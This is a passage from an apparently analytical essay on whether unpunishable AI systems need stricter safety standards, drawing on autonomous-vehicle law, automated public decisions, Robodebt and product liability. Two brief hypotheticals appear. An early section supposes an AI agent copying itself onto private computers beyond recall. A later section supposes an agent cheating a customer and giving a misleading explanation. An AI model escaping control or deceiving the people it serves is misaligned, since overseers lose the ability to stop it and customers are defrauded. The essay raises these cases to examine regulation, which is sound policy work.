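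The possibility of an unknown fault is a good reason to want a margin over a measured crash rate, but it has nothing to do with punishment, because the threat of punishment wouldn't remove a fault that neither the cars nor their makers knew about. A margin is also a rather blunt remedy. If the company installs each update on 1 per cent of its cars first, and the fault appears within days, far fewer people will die than if it had updated every car at once.

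Irreversible harm is a weaker reason for delay than it first appears, because delay can cause it too. Nobody can compensate a pedestrian killed by a self-driving car, or the people human drivers kill while the regulator holds such cars back. Irreversibility favours waiting when the release itself is hard to undo. California ordered Waymo's cars off its freeways, but nobody may be able to recall an AI agent that has copied itself onto private computers. Such an agent would also be hard to punish, but the reason for caution is that nobody could stop it. An agent that feared punishment would be just as worrying if it could do great damage by mistake before anyone caught it.

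Pedestrians who never take a taxi could also object to bearing new risks without sharing the benefits, whether or not anyone can punish the car. But delaying deployment also leaves people to be hurt in crashes that the cars would have avoided, and many of those people are pedestrians. If Waymo's figures are right, human drivers would have had 94 crashes that injured pedestrians over the distance in which its cars had 7.

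Punishability may make some difference to performance outside tested conditions. Waymo's published comparison covers city streets in places with little snow, and it does not include the cars' trouble with closed freeway lanes. A person driving in snow for the first time will probably slow down, partly for fear of crashing and partly for fear of losing her licence. Software has neither fear, so its developer has to program or train it to be cautious in unfamiliar situations.

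But a stricter standard for city streets would not have revealed the freeway fault. It makes more sense to allow the cars only where somebody has tested them, and to ask for new evidence before they go anywhere else. People in Phoenix could then have a safer taxi before it can handle snow in Minneapolis.

### A medical case

Delay may do even more harm in medicine. Suppose a developer has tested a diagnostic system only in simulation, where the system and a group of generalist physicians work through made-up cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On fairly typical emergency cases, the system is right 80 per cent of the time and the physicians 47 per cent. On very hard cases, the figures are 83 per cent for the system and 36 per cent for the physicians.

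The system then makes between a quarter and two-fifths as many mistakes as the physicians. It would meet a twofold safety margin on both sets of cases, but not a fivefold one. If the emergency figures held for real patients, a hospital seeing 1,000 such patients a month would make 330 more wrong diagnoses for each month it delayed using the system.

The simulation could not show whether its results would hold for real patients. A real patient may forget a symptom, be too ill to answer questions, or be harmed by an unnecessary test. Generalists are also a weak baseline for the hardest cases, which a hospital would normally send to a specialist.

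These reasons support a heavier burden of proof, in the form of a trial with real patients, but not a fivefold bar. They would apply equally to a new drug. During the trial, the hospital could let the system offer second opinions while doctors made the final decisions and remained answerable for them. Patients would lose the benefit of the system's correct diagnosis only when their doctor rejected it.

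## Self-driving vehicles: who is sanctioned and what standard is set

A driverless taxi has no driver to answer for bad driving, whereas a hospital that uses AI only for second opinions still has a doctor who answers for the diagnosis. Legislators have therefore had to decide who is responsible for the taxi's driving and how well its software must drive. If they thought the lack of a punishable driver justified a stricter safety margin, we would expect to find that margin in traffic law.

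Britain has one of the most detailed schemes. UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* removes much of the occupant's criminal liability and puts a company in the driver's place. Most of the scheme is not yet running. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026), rules on permits for automated taxis and buses took effect in May 2026, but much of the scheme still depended on further regulations in July. Beyond the Vote (2026), summarising a parliamentary committee's correspondence, reports that the full framework is expected in late 2027.

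### The occupant's immunity

The Act covers vehicles that can drive with nobody watching the road. Some of them will have a "user-in-charge", a person who sits where they could take control but is not driving. This person commits no offence through how the car drives itself, so a court cannot convict them if it jumps a red light.

The immunity does not cover the user's own condition, so a court can still convict a drunk user of drink-driving. Users also lose it if they tamper with the equipment so that the car drives itself somewhere it is not authorised to.

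The car may prompt the user to take over by a deadline. After that, the user is generally responsible for the driving again, even if they were asleep. But the car must be able to cope safely with a user who fails to respond, and if it fails to do so and causes an offence, the user remains immune. Someone who takes over just as the car is getting into trouble need only do what a careful and competent driver could reasonably do from that point.

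### The company that answers instead

Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company with general responsibility for keeping it safe and legal. The company must be of good repute and good financial standing. The financial condition should keep out firms that could not pay for the harm they cause, which is Shavell's judgment-proof problem. If a vehicle has no user-in-charge, a licensed operator must also detect and deal with problems during the journey.

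Suppose a British driverless taxi speeds up at an amber light and breaks a pedestrian's leg. Officials would first ask whether the taxi had committed a "traffic infraction", meaning something that would have been an offence if a person had been driving. They must assume that nobody can prove anything about this imaginary driver's state of mind. This assumption works well for careless driving, which courts judge by how well the vehicle was driven, but it excludes offences that require knowledge or intent. The test resembles the objective standards that Ayres and Balkin recommend.

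The transport secretary could then order the company to stop its taxis from doing this again, order it to compensate the pedestrian, fine it, or suspend or withdraw the taxi's authorisation. One infraction is enough for any of these. The government has yet to set a maximum fine, which it may link to the company's turnover.

The pedestrian could also claim on the taxi's insurance. *Criminal Liability in AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicles* (Singh and Singh, 2025) describes an earlier British law, from 2018, that makes the insurer pay when a self-driving vehicle injures someone. Government inspectors could also investigate the crash to find its cause and reduce future risk, but not to decide who was to blame.

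### Prison for hiding a danger

A human driver who broke the pedestrian's leg through careless driving could go to prison for up to two years. Under the Act, nobody goes to prison just because the software drove carelessly. Its prison terms are mostly for people who hide information or put vehicles on the road that should not be there.

| Who | What they did | Longest prison term |
|---|---|---|
| People responsible at the company | Ignored an official demand for information | 2 years |
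| People responsible at the company | Gave false safety information or withheld it | 5 years |
| People responsible at the company | Did so, and the hidden danger killed or seriously injured someone | 14 years |
| Anyone | Used a driverless vehicle without authorisation or a licensed operator | 2 years, or life if it killed someone |
| User-in-charge | Used a self-driving car in an obviously dangerous state | 2 years, or life if it killed someone |

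Under the Act, the government can require a company to nominate an individual to be responsible for its safety information. If the company gives false information, the nominee is guilty too, unless they can prove that they took all reasonable precautions. Senior managers are guilty if they consented to the offence or connived in it. Danaher feared that making managers answer for machines would produce scapegoats. The Act guards against this by requiring nominees to consent to the role and allowing them the defence of reasonable precautions.

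Suppose the taxi company's own tests had shown that its cars tended to speed up at amber lights, and the company left this out of its application. After the crash, the people responsible could face up to 14 years in prison. If the company had reported the fault and the government had authorised the taxi anyway, they would not have committed this offence. Prosecutors could still use other laws, such as corporate manslaughter law if the company's gross failures caused a death.

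The threat of prison therefore encourages honesty more than careful driving. This is reasonable, because a regulator cannot set a sensible rule if the company hides what it knows. The American prosecution of Cruise also concerned a misleading report.

### Choosing the standard

The government must write a statement of safety principles, which officials will use to decide whether a vehicle drives safely enough. Under the Act, these principles must aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for safer roads overall. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026) describes "careful and competent" as the legal benchmark for human driving. Ministers can therefore hold the software to the same standard as people or a higher one, but not a lower one.

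The Department for Transport asked for views on a draft in June 2026. Its consultation document, *Automated vehicles* (2026), recounts the earlier debate. The Law Commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland, whose four-year review led to the Act, had considered three standards for the cars: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. Respondents all agreed that the cars should be safer than human drivers in general but disagreed about the rest, and the Commissions recommended leaving the choice to the transport secretary.

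The previous government then proposed the competent and careful driver as the standard. In its consultation, 56 per cent of respondents were in favour and 39 per cent against. Some respondents wanted a more ambitious standard, while others doubted that the cars could meet this one or that it would reduce collisions, so the 39 per cent does not measure support for a stricter standard.

### The public workshops

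The Department for Transport also commissioned six workshops, described in its *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026). They brought together 84 drivers and non-drivers from Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk, who questioned experts and discussed how a self-driving car should handle various situations. The share of those surveyed who thought "careful and competent" was a reasonable benchmark rose from 37.9 per cent before the workshops to 72.6 per cent afterwards.

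Much of this change may have come from how the organisers explained the phrase. They showed participants a scale of driving quality that ranked careful and competent drivers above average ones, and people accepted the benchmark only once they understood this. The researchers even equate careful and competent drivers with "the very best drivers", whereas the law expects careful and competent driving from everyone who holds a licence. Some participants may therefore have endorsed a stricter standard than the one the government is proposing.

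A non-driver in Leicester used punishment to argue against a stricter standard for automated cars. The participant said that people allow human drivers "a certain level of leniency", because banning everyone after a single accident would be unfair, and thought automated cars should get the same chance. Some non-drivers in Norfolk wanted automated systems to exceed human standards, and one argued that their whole purpose was to reduce deaths.

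A driver in Leicester worried that companies would put all their effort into the early cars and then let standards slip. Continued monitoring would help prevent this, but a stricter entrance test would do little. When asked what evidence of safety people would trust most, 35 of the 84 respondents chose independent certification or audits, and only 16 chose real-world crash data.

### The case against a higher standard

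The government proposes to require only that self-driving vehicles match careful and competent drivers, partly because nobody has defined a higher standard that officials could measure. Many of the behaviours people suggested for a higher standard, such as adapting to unexpected conditions, were the same ones they suggested for careful and competent driving.

This objection is weaker than it looks, because "careful and competent" has no agreed measure either. Some proposals for a higher standard would also be easy to test. The Department for Transport's summary of 80 responses to an earlier call for evidence, also titled *Automated vehicles* (2026), includes a suggestion that cars should react faster than the 1.6 seconds courts consider reasonable for a human driver. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering an assessment based on drivers good enough to train as driving examiners.

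The department's better argument against a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, is that Britain has no large self-driving fleets, so developers could not collect enough data to show that they had met it. Kalra and Paddock's calculations support this, since even a large fleet needs years to demonstrate a low death rate. The department instead proposes to test how the cars behave, for example whether they anticipate hazards. It expects cars that behave like careful drivers to be as safe, but a car could pass every test and still have a rare, lethal fault. The government will be able to check how safe the cars are only later, through the annual monitoring that the Act requires.

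The department also expects a higher standard to slow authorisation and so delay the safety benefits. It cites Waymo's crash record as evidence that such benefits are realistic. This is the same objection as premise 5, although the department does not estimate how many deaths a delay would cause.

Respondents who wanted a higher standard argued that the cars have better sensors than people and never get distracted, that matching human drivers would mean accepting the present number of deaths, and that the public forgives human errors more readily than machine errors. The summary does not list the impossibility of punishing a car among their reasons. The point about forgiveness comes closest to it, but someone who forgives a careless driver is not usually thinking about how to punish him.

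Two requirements in the draft principles could make the standard stricter than it sounds. Any comparison with human drivers must use people who are sober and attentive and who obey the rules, which excludes many of the drivers who worsen the average. The cars must also not disproportionately increase the risk to any group of road users. A fleet that injured far fewer people overall but 25 per cent more pedestrians would probably fail this test.

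The consultation closed on 9 September 2026. ITS UK, an industry body, supports the draft in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). The government does not appear to have published its response yet.

### The United Nations regulation

The department also objects that a higher standard would not match a new international rule. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a United Nations forum approved the first global regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the software must drive at least as well as a competent human. Manufacturers must demonstrate this through simulation, track tests and road trials. They must also fit data recorders, keep reporting on performance after release and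 submit to audits of how they manage safety.

The regulation is not yet in force. UN News expected it to take effect within about a month, but a formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the countries in the underlying treaty six months to object. If more than a fifth of them object, the regulation fails. Otherwise it takes effect at the end of January 2027.

The regulation requires safety "at least equivalent" to that of a competent and careful driver, so it does not forbid safer cars. But the treaty exists so that countries can recognise one another's approvals, and if Britain set a stricter standard, a manufacturer with a foreign approval would have to pass a further British test. This would probably add cost and delay, but that does not show that the international standard is high enough.

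The regulation covers vehicles and their manufacturers, and leaves each country to decide whom to prosecute after a crash. Its drafters could therefore agree on a performance standard close to the human one without settling who would be prosecuted instead of the driver.

### California's notices

California dealt with the missing driver more directly, because its police had nobody to ticket. According to the car blog Wheelfront, the state's traffic law tied citations to "drivers", and police departments read the word literally. When a driverless car made an illegal turn, the company usually faced no penalty. A DMV spokesman told the Los Angeles Times that the new notices of noncompliance were meant to close this gap (*Waymos, robotaxis can now be ticketed by California police. But how?*, 2026).

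An officer who sees a violation can now tell the car's remote operator that a notice is coming, according to the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026). The notice carries no fine. In a statement quoted by The Washington Times (2026), the DMV says it will investigate and decide what, if anything, the company must fix, and that the company's permit is at risk if it cannot fix the problem.

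A human driver has to pay the fine even if she never repeats the mistake, whereas a company that repairs its software may lose nothing. This is lenient if tickets are meant to punish. But an ordinary traffic fine would barely affect a company the size of Waymo, while it loses business every day under the DMV's freeway ban of November 2026, which Paoletto reported. Under the British scheme, officials can both fine a company for an infraction and order it to prevent the next one.

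California introduced the notices together with new requirements for test miles and safety cases. Those requirements demand more evidence from companies, but they do not set a lower permitted rate of harm to make up for the missing driver. The DMV dealt with the missing driver by having the notices sent to the manufacturer instead.

### When a human was still at the wheel

Courts have continued to punish people who were supposed to be supervising a car. In 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. Its safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and intervene, but police found that her phone had been streaming a television programme. A county prosecutor saw no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but in 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and was sentenced to three years of supervised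 probation.

Federal investigators found that Vasquez had failed to watch the road and that Uber had supervised its safety drivers poorly. The software had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian. Vasquez was the easiest person to punish, but Uber had more control than she did over the software and over how closely its drivers watched the road.

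Tesla's Autopilot also requires constant supervision. In 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot ran a red light near Los Angeles and hit another car, killing two people. The driver, Kevin Aziz Riad, pleaded no contest to vehicular manslaughter and received two years' probation.

The immunity in the British Act would not have protected either driver, because it applies only to authorised vehicles that need no monitoring. If an authorised car hit a pedestrian while the person in the driving seat was watching television, officials would pursue the company instead of that person.

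Other countries still rely more on a human driver. Singh and Singh write that Indian law assumes a person is driving, so a court would probably hold that person responsible even after a faulty software update, unless they could show otherwise. Chinese guidelines for road tests require a safety driver who can take over, and generally make whoever conducts the test liable for any damage.

These cases also make it doubtful that keeping a punishable person in the car can substitute for safer software. Vasquez and Riad could both have gone to prison, and that threat did not make them pay attention. Two crashes cannot show how many others the threat prevented, but supervising a car that nearly always drives well is tedious, and fear of punishment may not keep people alert for hours.

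### A new defendant and a similar bar

With no driver to punish, Britain and California both hold a company responsible for the driving. The British proposal and the UN regulation set the performance standard at what is expected of a careful or competent person. Neither the British Act nor the government's consultation gives the loss of a punishable driver as a reason for a higher standard.

That standard can be well above average human performance. In the earlier example of a hundred drivers, a car that matched the careful ones was twice as safe as the average. Such a car would still have no safety margin in the legal sense, because the law holds every human driver to the same standard. The standard exceeds the average because many people break the rules despite the threat of punishment, not because software can't be punished.

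Regulators do require more evidence of safety from software than from human drivers. A learner can get a licence after a short practical test, whereas a manufacturer has to provide a safety case, simulations and road trials, and then keep reporting for as long as its cars are in use. Shavell's model would justify some of this difference, but regulators would need much of the same evidence even if software could be deterred by punishment, because one faulty update can affect thousands of cars.

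A legislature can decline to set a stricter standard for commercial reasons, without considering whether victims are owed one, so these laws do not prove the argument for a margin wrong. Governments want the industry's investment, and some respondents to the British call for evidence warned that a stricter standard would drive it away.

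## Automated decisions in public services, medicine and finance

Software that refuses a loan or stops a benefit usually works alongside human staff, so legislators have more ways to fill the accountability gap than they do with driverless taxis. The gap arises when no person or body has to explain a harm, pay for it or face a sanction. Legislators can require a human to take part in the decision, name a manager who must answer for it, make the producer pay without proof of fault, or require permission or an audit. As with traffic law, the question is whether any of these rules includes a safety margin to compensate for the lack of a wrongdoer to punish.

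### A human in the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions that software makes alone, such as the refusal of a mortgage. The law firm Freshfields describes the very similar British version as largely prohibiting such decisions. An organisation may still automate them if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. Regulators can fine an organisation that breaks the article up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

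Article 22 restricts automated decisions whatever their error rate. A bank needs an exception to let software decide loan applications alone, even if the software wrongly refuses only one applicant in 1,000, but it needs none to use loan officers who wrongly refuse one in ten. This is the closest that existing law comes to the IBM slide, though it calls for human involvement rather than more accurate software.

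A company might try to avoid the article by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The agency had calculated how likely a woman was to repay a loan, and a lender had turned her down. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender relied on it heavily. The agency could then be answerable even though the lender refused the loan.

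Since 5 February 2026, Britain's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has let organisations make most kinds of significant decision by software alone. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from a ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards. Organisations must tell people about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. Human review therefore now comes after the decision, and someone who never asks for it may never get it. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records.

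Under the Act, a decision counts as automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations about what is meaningful. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's public sector, says that review must be timely, competent and more than token. The test for the intelligence services is weaker. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them, so a decision would not count as entirely automated if an officer could have opened the file but never did.

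The EU's AI Act adds rules for "high-risk" systems, including many that assess people for benefits, credit or jobs. Developers must design these systems so that a person can understand their limits, notice malfunctions and stop the system. Under *Article 14*, the person must also be able to stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. Deployers must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*. Companies that break these rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover, but each country decides how far its public bodies can be fined. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and does not compare it with a human's.

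Most of this is not yet in force. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use by those dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly. Existing systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

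### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

All these rules rely on the reviewer noticing when the machine is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists classified 82 per cent of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80 and 20 per cent.

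Nobody could sue the radiologists over an experiment, so they might have been more careful with real patients. There is some evidence for this in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), where Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people relying on an automated aid made fewer errors of this kind when they had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. This supports the safety half of premise 3, since a human who expects to answer for a decision checks the machine more carefully. But the effect depends on what the reviewer has to answer for, so a benefits office that judges its staff by how many files they close would probably not get it.

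A careful reviewer can also introduce more errors than they correct. Suppose a program decides 1,000 applications and gets 40 wrong. A reviewer corrects half of those mistakes but also overturns 3 per cent of the 960 correct decisions, which adds about 29 errors and brings the total to 49. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found a similar pattern across 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them tended to help when the human was the better of the two and to do harm when the AI was. A rule that requires human involvement in every decision may therefore do the most harm where the software is most accurate.

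The reviewer may also take the blame for mistakes she had no real chance of preventing. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish (2019) calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and the human operator of an automated system can likewise absorb the blame and protect the system and its makers. A caseworker who has three minutes for each file and cannot see how the software reached its score is in this position. Because she signed the decision, the victim has someone to punish, but punishing her would do little to prevent the next mistake.

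The AI Act's requirement that reviewers have competence and authority should help if it is enforced. Warning reviewers about automation bias probably won't be enough. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act concentrates on developers and does not adequately address how system design and context of use cause the bias. Even if a developer adds an on-screen warning, the deployer still decides how many files a caseworker must finish each day.

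### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used no AI, and the law could in principle punish the ministers, senior officials and lawyers involved. Between about July 2015 and November 2019, a government computer took people's income from tax records, spread it evenly over a period, and compared the result with the income they had reported each fortnight while claiming benefits. If the figures differed and the person could not explain why, the government decided they owed it money.

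Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then claimed benefits for the other six and truthfully reported no income. The computer would average her earnings over all 26 fortnights of the year and count A$1,000 as undeclared income in every fortnight for which she claimed. She would have to find old payslips to prove otherwise.

The Australian government had no proper legal basis for demanding money based on income averaging alone. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It continued even though a tribunal had repeatedly rejected averaging and lawyers had advised that the practice was unlawful. Justice Beach wrote that the illegality was certainly clear by 2017, more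 than two years before the scheme ended. He also referred to many documented deaths connected with the debts.

The victims sued in November 2019 and settled in 2021 for about A$112 million. The judge was not convinced that the government had known from the start that the scheme was unlawful, and The New Daily's *'Shameful chapter'* (2021) reported that he preferred to assume a "stuff-up" rather than a conspiracy. A royal commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, then uncovered much more and in July 2023 referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* identifies them as five officials and Scott Morrison, a former prime minister who had been social services minister while the government prepared the scheme.

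The anti-corruption commission at first refused to investigate, saying in June 2024 that it was unlikely to find significant new evidence, according to The New Daily (2024). It began an investigation in April 2025, almost ten years after the scheme started. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* found that two of the officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled another department while it was preparing the proposal for ministers in 2015, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission made no such finding against Morrison or the other three.

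It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors either, because it did not have enough admissible evidence to prove a crime. Key admissions from the investigation cannot be used in a criminal court. Investigators who can compel people to talk learn more about what went wrong, but it may then be harder to punish anyone for it.

The court approved a further A$475 million for the victims in June 2026. About 125,000 people had registered, according to SBS. If all of them qualify, they will receive an average of about A$3,500 each after the litigation funder takes its A$35 million. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, fixed payments are expected between October 2026 and March 2027, and payments to people who want an individual assessment are expected to start in mid-2028. Some victims will have waited up to 13 years by then. Taxpayers are paying the compensation,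 so it costs the people who ran the scheme almost nothing.

The harm happened even though the people involved could be punished. This counts against the view that the threat of punishment makes human decisions safe and that only machines need extra protection. It also counts against the view that society can leave a machine's mistakes to the people in charge of it. A performance standard would have helped, even one no stricter than the standard for humans. If officials had checked a few hundred of the debts against payslips before sending out the rest, they would probably have seen that averaging did not work.

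### A named manager

One reason no one was held to account for Robodebt is that responsibility was spread over two departments, their lawyers and several ministers. British financial regulators try to avoid this by settling in advance who is responsible for what. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in 2016, regulators approve a firm's senior managers, and each manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can fine or ban that manager, but only by showing that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

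UK regulators have fined an individual manager over a failed computer system. In April 2018 TSB, a bank with 5.2 million customers, moved its accounts to a new platform, and many customers could not access their money. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, also fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. He had not caused the faults himself, but he had failed to take reasonable steps to make sure the bank was supervising its supplier properly, including checking whether the supplier was ready.

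The same reasoning would apply to a manager who buys an AI system without asking how its developer tested it. Holding the manager liable would restore some of the personal fear that disappears when software replaces an employee, and the person who feels it would have the power to stop the project. As under the Automated Vehicles Act, a manager who took reasonable steps would not be liable.

That defence limits what the regime can do about AI. If a fault was unforeseeable, the manager has done nothing wrong and regulators cannot punish her. The regime also sets no separate standard for software. A bank has to treat its customers properly whether a clerk or a program deals with them.

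### Payment without proof of fault

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. Victims can get compensation from the producer without proving that anyone was at fault, but they must prove that the product was defective and that the defect harmed them. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it will cover products that reach the market after that date.

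The directive contradicts Matthias's view of machines that learn. Its preamble states that a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the resulting harm. The manufacturer can also be liable for a faulty update, or for failing to supply one needed for safety. Manufacturers have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though countries may restrict this defence.

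An injured patient could find it almost impossible to prove a defect in a complex AI system. A court can therefore presume a defect if the company fails to hand over relevant evidence, or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that a defect is likely. These rules ease the patient's burden of proof without changing how safe the product has to be.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Of these rules, this is the only one whose standard could easily rise above human performance. The Court of Justice decided in 2015 that patients with pacemakers are entitled to expect a particularly high level of safety, because they are vulnerable and a failure could kill them. It added that if some devices in a series may be faulty, a court can treat every device in the series as defective without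 finding a fault in that particular device. An AI system that adjusts insulin doses might have to meet a similar standard, and all its copies would share any fault. But the court based the high standard on patients' vulnerability and the danger of failure, not on pacemakers' inability to be punished.

The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not a wrongly refused loan or benefit, so it would do little for people in the position of most Robodebt victims. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help with a wider range of harms, including discrimination. Victims would still have had to show that someone was at fault, but courts could in some cases have presumed that the fault led to what the AI did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. People harmed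 by unfair automated decisions must therefore rely mostly on data protection law, discrimination law and national negligence law. The new directive also does not require producers to carry insurance, so a small company may be unable to pay compensation.

### Permission and audits

Medicine has the longest history of testing machines before use. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, a system that examines photographs of the eyes of people with diabetes and decides whether they need to see a specialist, without a doctor having to interpret the images. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested it on 900 patients at ten primary care sites in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*. The trial required the system to detect more than 85 per cent of patients with diabetic eye disease and correctly clear more than 82.5 per cent of those without it. The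 results were about 87 and 91 per cent.

That bar seems to have been higher than the human one. The researchers cite earlier studies in which eye specialists who examined patients directly found between 33 and 73 per cent of the cases that expert readers could identify from photographs. Punishability does not explain the difference, though, because regulators routinely compare new diagnostic tests, including blood tests, with the best available method. The bar was also fairly easy to meet, since the trial needed hundreds of patients, whereas a car company needs hundreds of millions of miles to prove a low death rate. Many other AI devices reach American hospitals by an easier route, which requires the company to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

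Utah has gone further by letting AI renew prescriptions. In January 2026 it began a pilot with the company Doctronic. At launch, the pilot covered about 190 common medicines for chronic conditions and excluded painkillers and drugs for attention deficit disorder. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, after which the system could renew prescriptions without their approval. The company took out malpractice insurance that covers the AI, so an injured patient has someone to claim from.

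Doctronic reported that its system's treatment plans matched those of doctors in 99.2 per cent of 500 urgent-care cases. This measure treats the doctor's plan as the right answer, so it cannot show that a system is better than a doctor. The review of 250 renewals is also modest evidence. Even if doctors found no errors, it would rule out only error rates above about 1.2 per cent, by the same arithmetic as for crash rates. A state may reasonably accept that uncertainty for refills of familiar medicines, particularly if some patients would otherwise run out.

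An Illinois law applies to the developer instead of the product. From 2028, it will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models. It is the first American state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026) in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. An audit can reveal that a company has neglected its own safety procedures, which gives regulators grounds to act before anyone is hurt. It cannot easily compare a model's performance with a human's, because the same model may draft letters for one customer and assess insurance claims for another.

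### Rules that assume knowledge and control

Most of these rules assume that an organisation understands and controls what it is doing. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (July 2026), Reed, Austria and colleagues examine that assumption in British rules on online content, data protection and finance, and in the EU's AI Act. They find that regulators expect firms to foresee the risks of their own activities, and expect humans to make the decisions and be able to explain them afterwards.

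An AI agent weakens all three expectations. Suppose a bank buys an agent to settle customers' complaints. The developer knows how the underlying model failed in tests but not how the bank will use it. A second company adapted the model for finance and may not have seen those test results. The bank knows its customers but knows least about the model. The agent chooses how to pursue the goal the bank sets, possibly with the help of other agents. If it cheats a customer, it can give a plausible explanation unrelated to how it reached the decision. Reed and colleagues point out that a regulator also can't infer much from one breach about whether the agent will commit another, so inspections after the event are less useful than they are with staff.

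Organisations cannot usually escape liability by blaming the software. After an automated scoring system marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters, the Dutch tax authority argued that no human had personally decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection authority rejected this argument because whoever chooses to use such a system is responsible for what it does. British financial regulators also seem unlikely to accept a system's autonomy as an excuse, though a 2026 review for the Financial Conduct Authority left the question to future reform.

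In practice, however, regulators are often lenient with firms that followed official guidance and had sensible procedures. Reed and colleagues think this turns an apparently absolute duty into something closer to due diligence. They also point out that a firm that monitors its AI closely collects evidence against itself, while one that barely monitors it can plausibly claim ignorance. Sanctions on companies can therefore discourage the monitoring that would reveal a fault. The British law on self-driving vehicles addresses this with prison sentences for hiding safety information, but that only works once somebody at the company has the information.

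*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from the economics of delegation. Employers normally keep employees honest through incentives, monitoring and the threat of enforcement. Kolt doubts these will work well on agents that act at great speed and scale and make decisions nobody can interpret. In his example, a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The user has not said which methods are off limits, and may not learn what the agent did until a customer complains.

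Reed and colleagues also describe a risk to whole systems. If many banks use agents built on similar models, the agents may all sell the same asset at once without any agreement between them. Humans can also act together without conspiring, as when frightened depositors start a bank run, so Reed and colleagues are wrong to claim that such correlated behaviour is always intentional among humans. But software could make it faster and more common, and fining one bank would not deter it if each bank's agent had behaved sensibly on its own.

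Reed and colleagues want regulators to put technical limits on what agents can do, make developers share what they know about risks, and monitor systems while they run, probably with the help of other AI systems. They do not propose a stricter performance bar, though their study would be a natural place to do so if these problems called for one. In Britain, the Treasury can already place a supplier under financial regulators' supervision if its failure could threaten the financial system, and Reed and colleagues expect the main AI developers to become candidates. Microsoft, which sells AI services to banks, helped fund the research.

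For most tasks, they suggest that an AI system should do at least as well as a human would in the same situation, which courts and professional bodies already know how to judge even without a measured error rate. Where performance can be measured, as with medical scans, they would start with human performance as the minimum and perhaps raise it as the technology improves.

Judging decisions one at a time could miss the danger of repeating an error at scale. The Robodebt system, for example, made the same mistake hundreds of thousands of times. A regulator using this standard would have to compare all of a system's decisions with those of a whole department, including how long a mistake would go unnoticed in each.

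Reed and colleagues also allow for a standard slightly below the human one. They write that if specialists are scarce, society might accept a diagnostic system that is a little less accurate than the average specialist but gives patients an answer much sooner.
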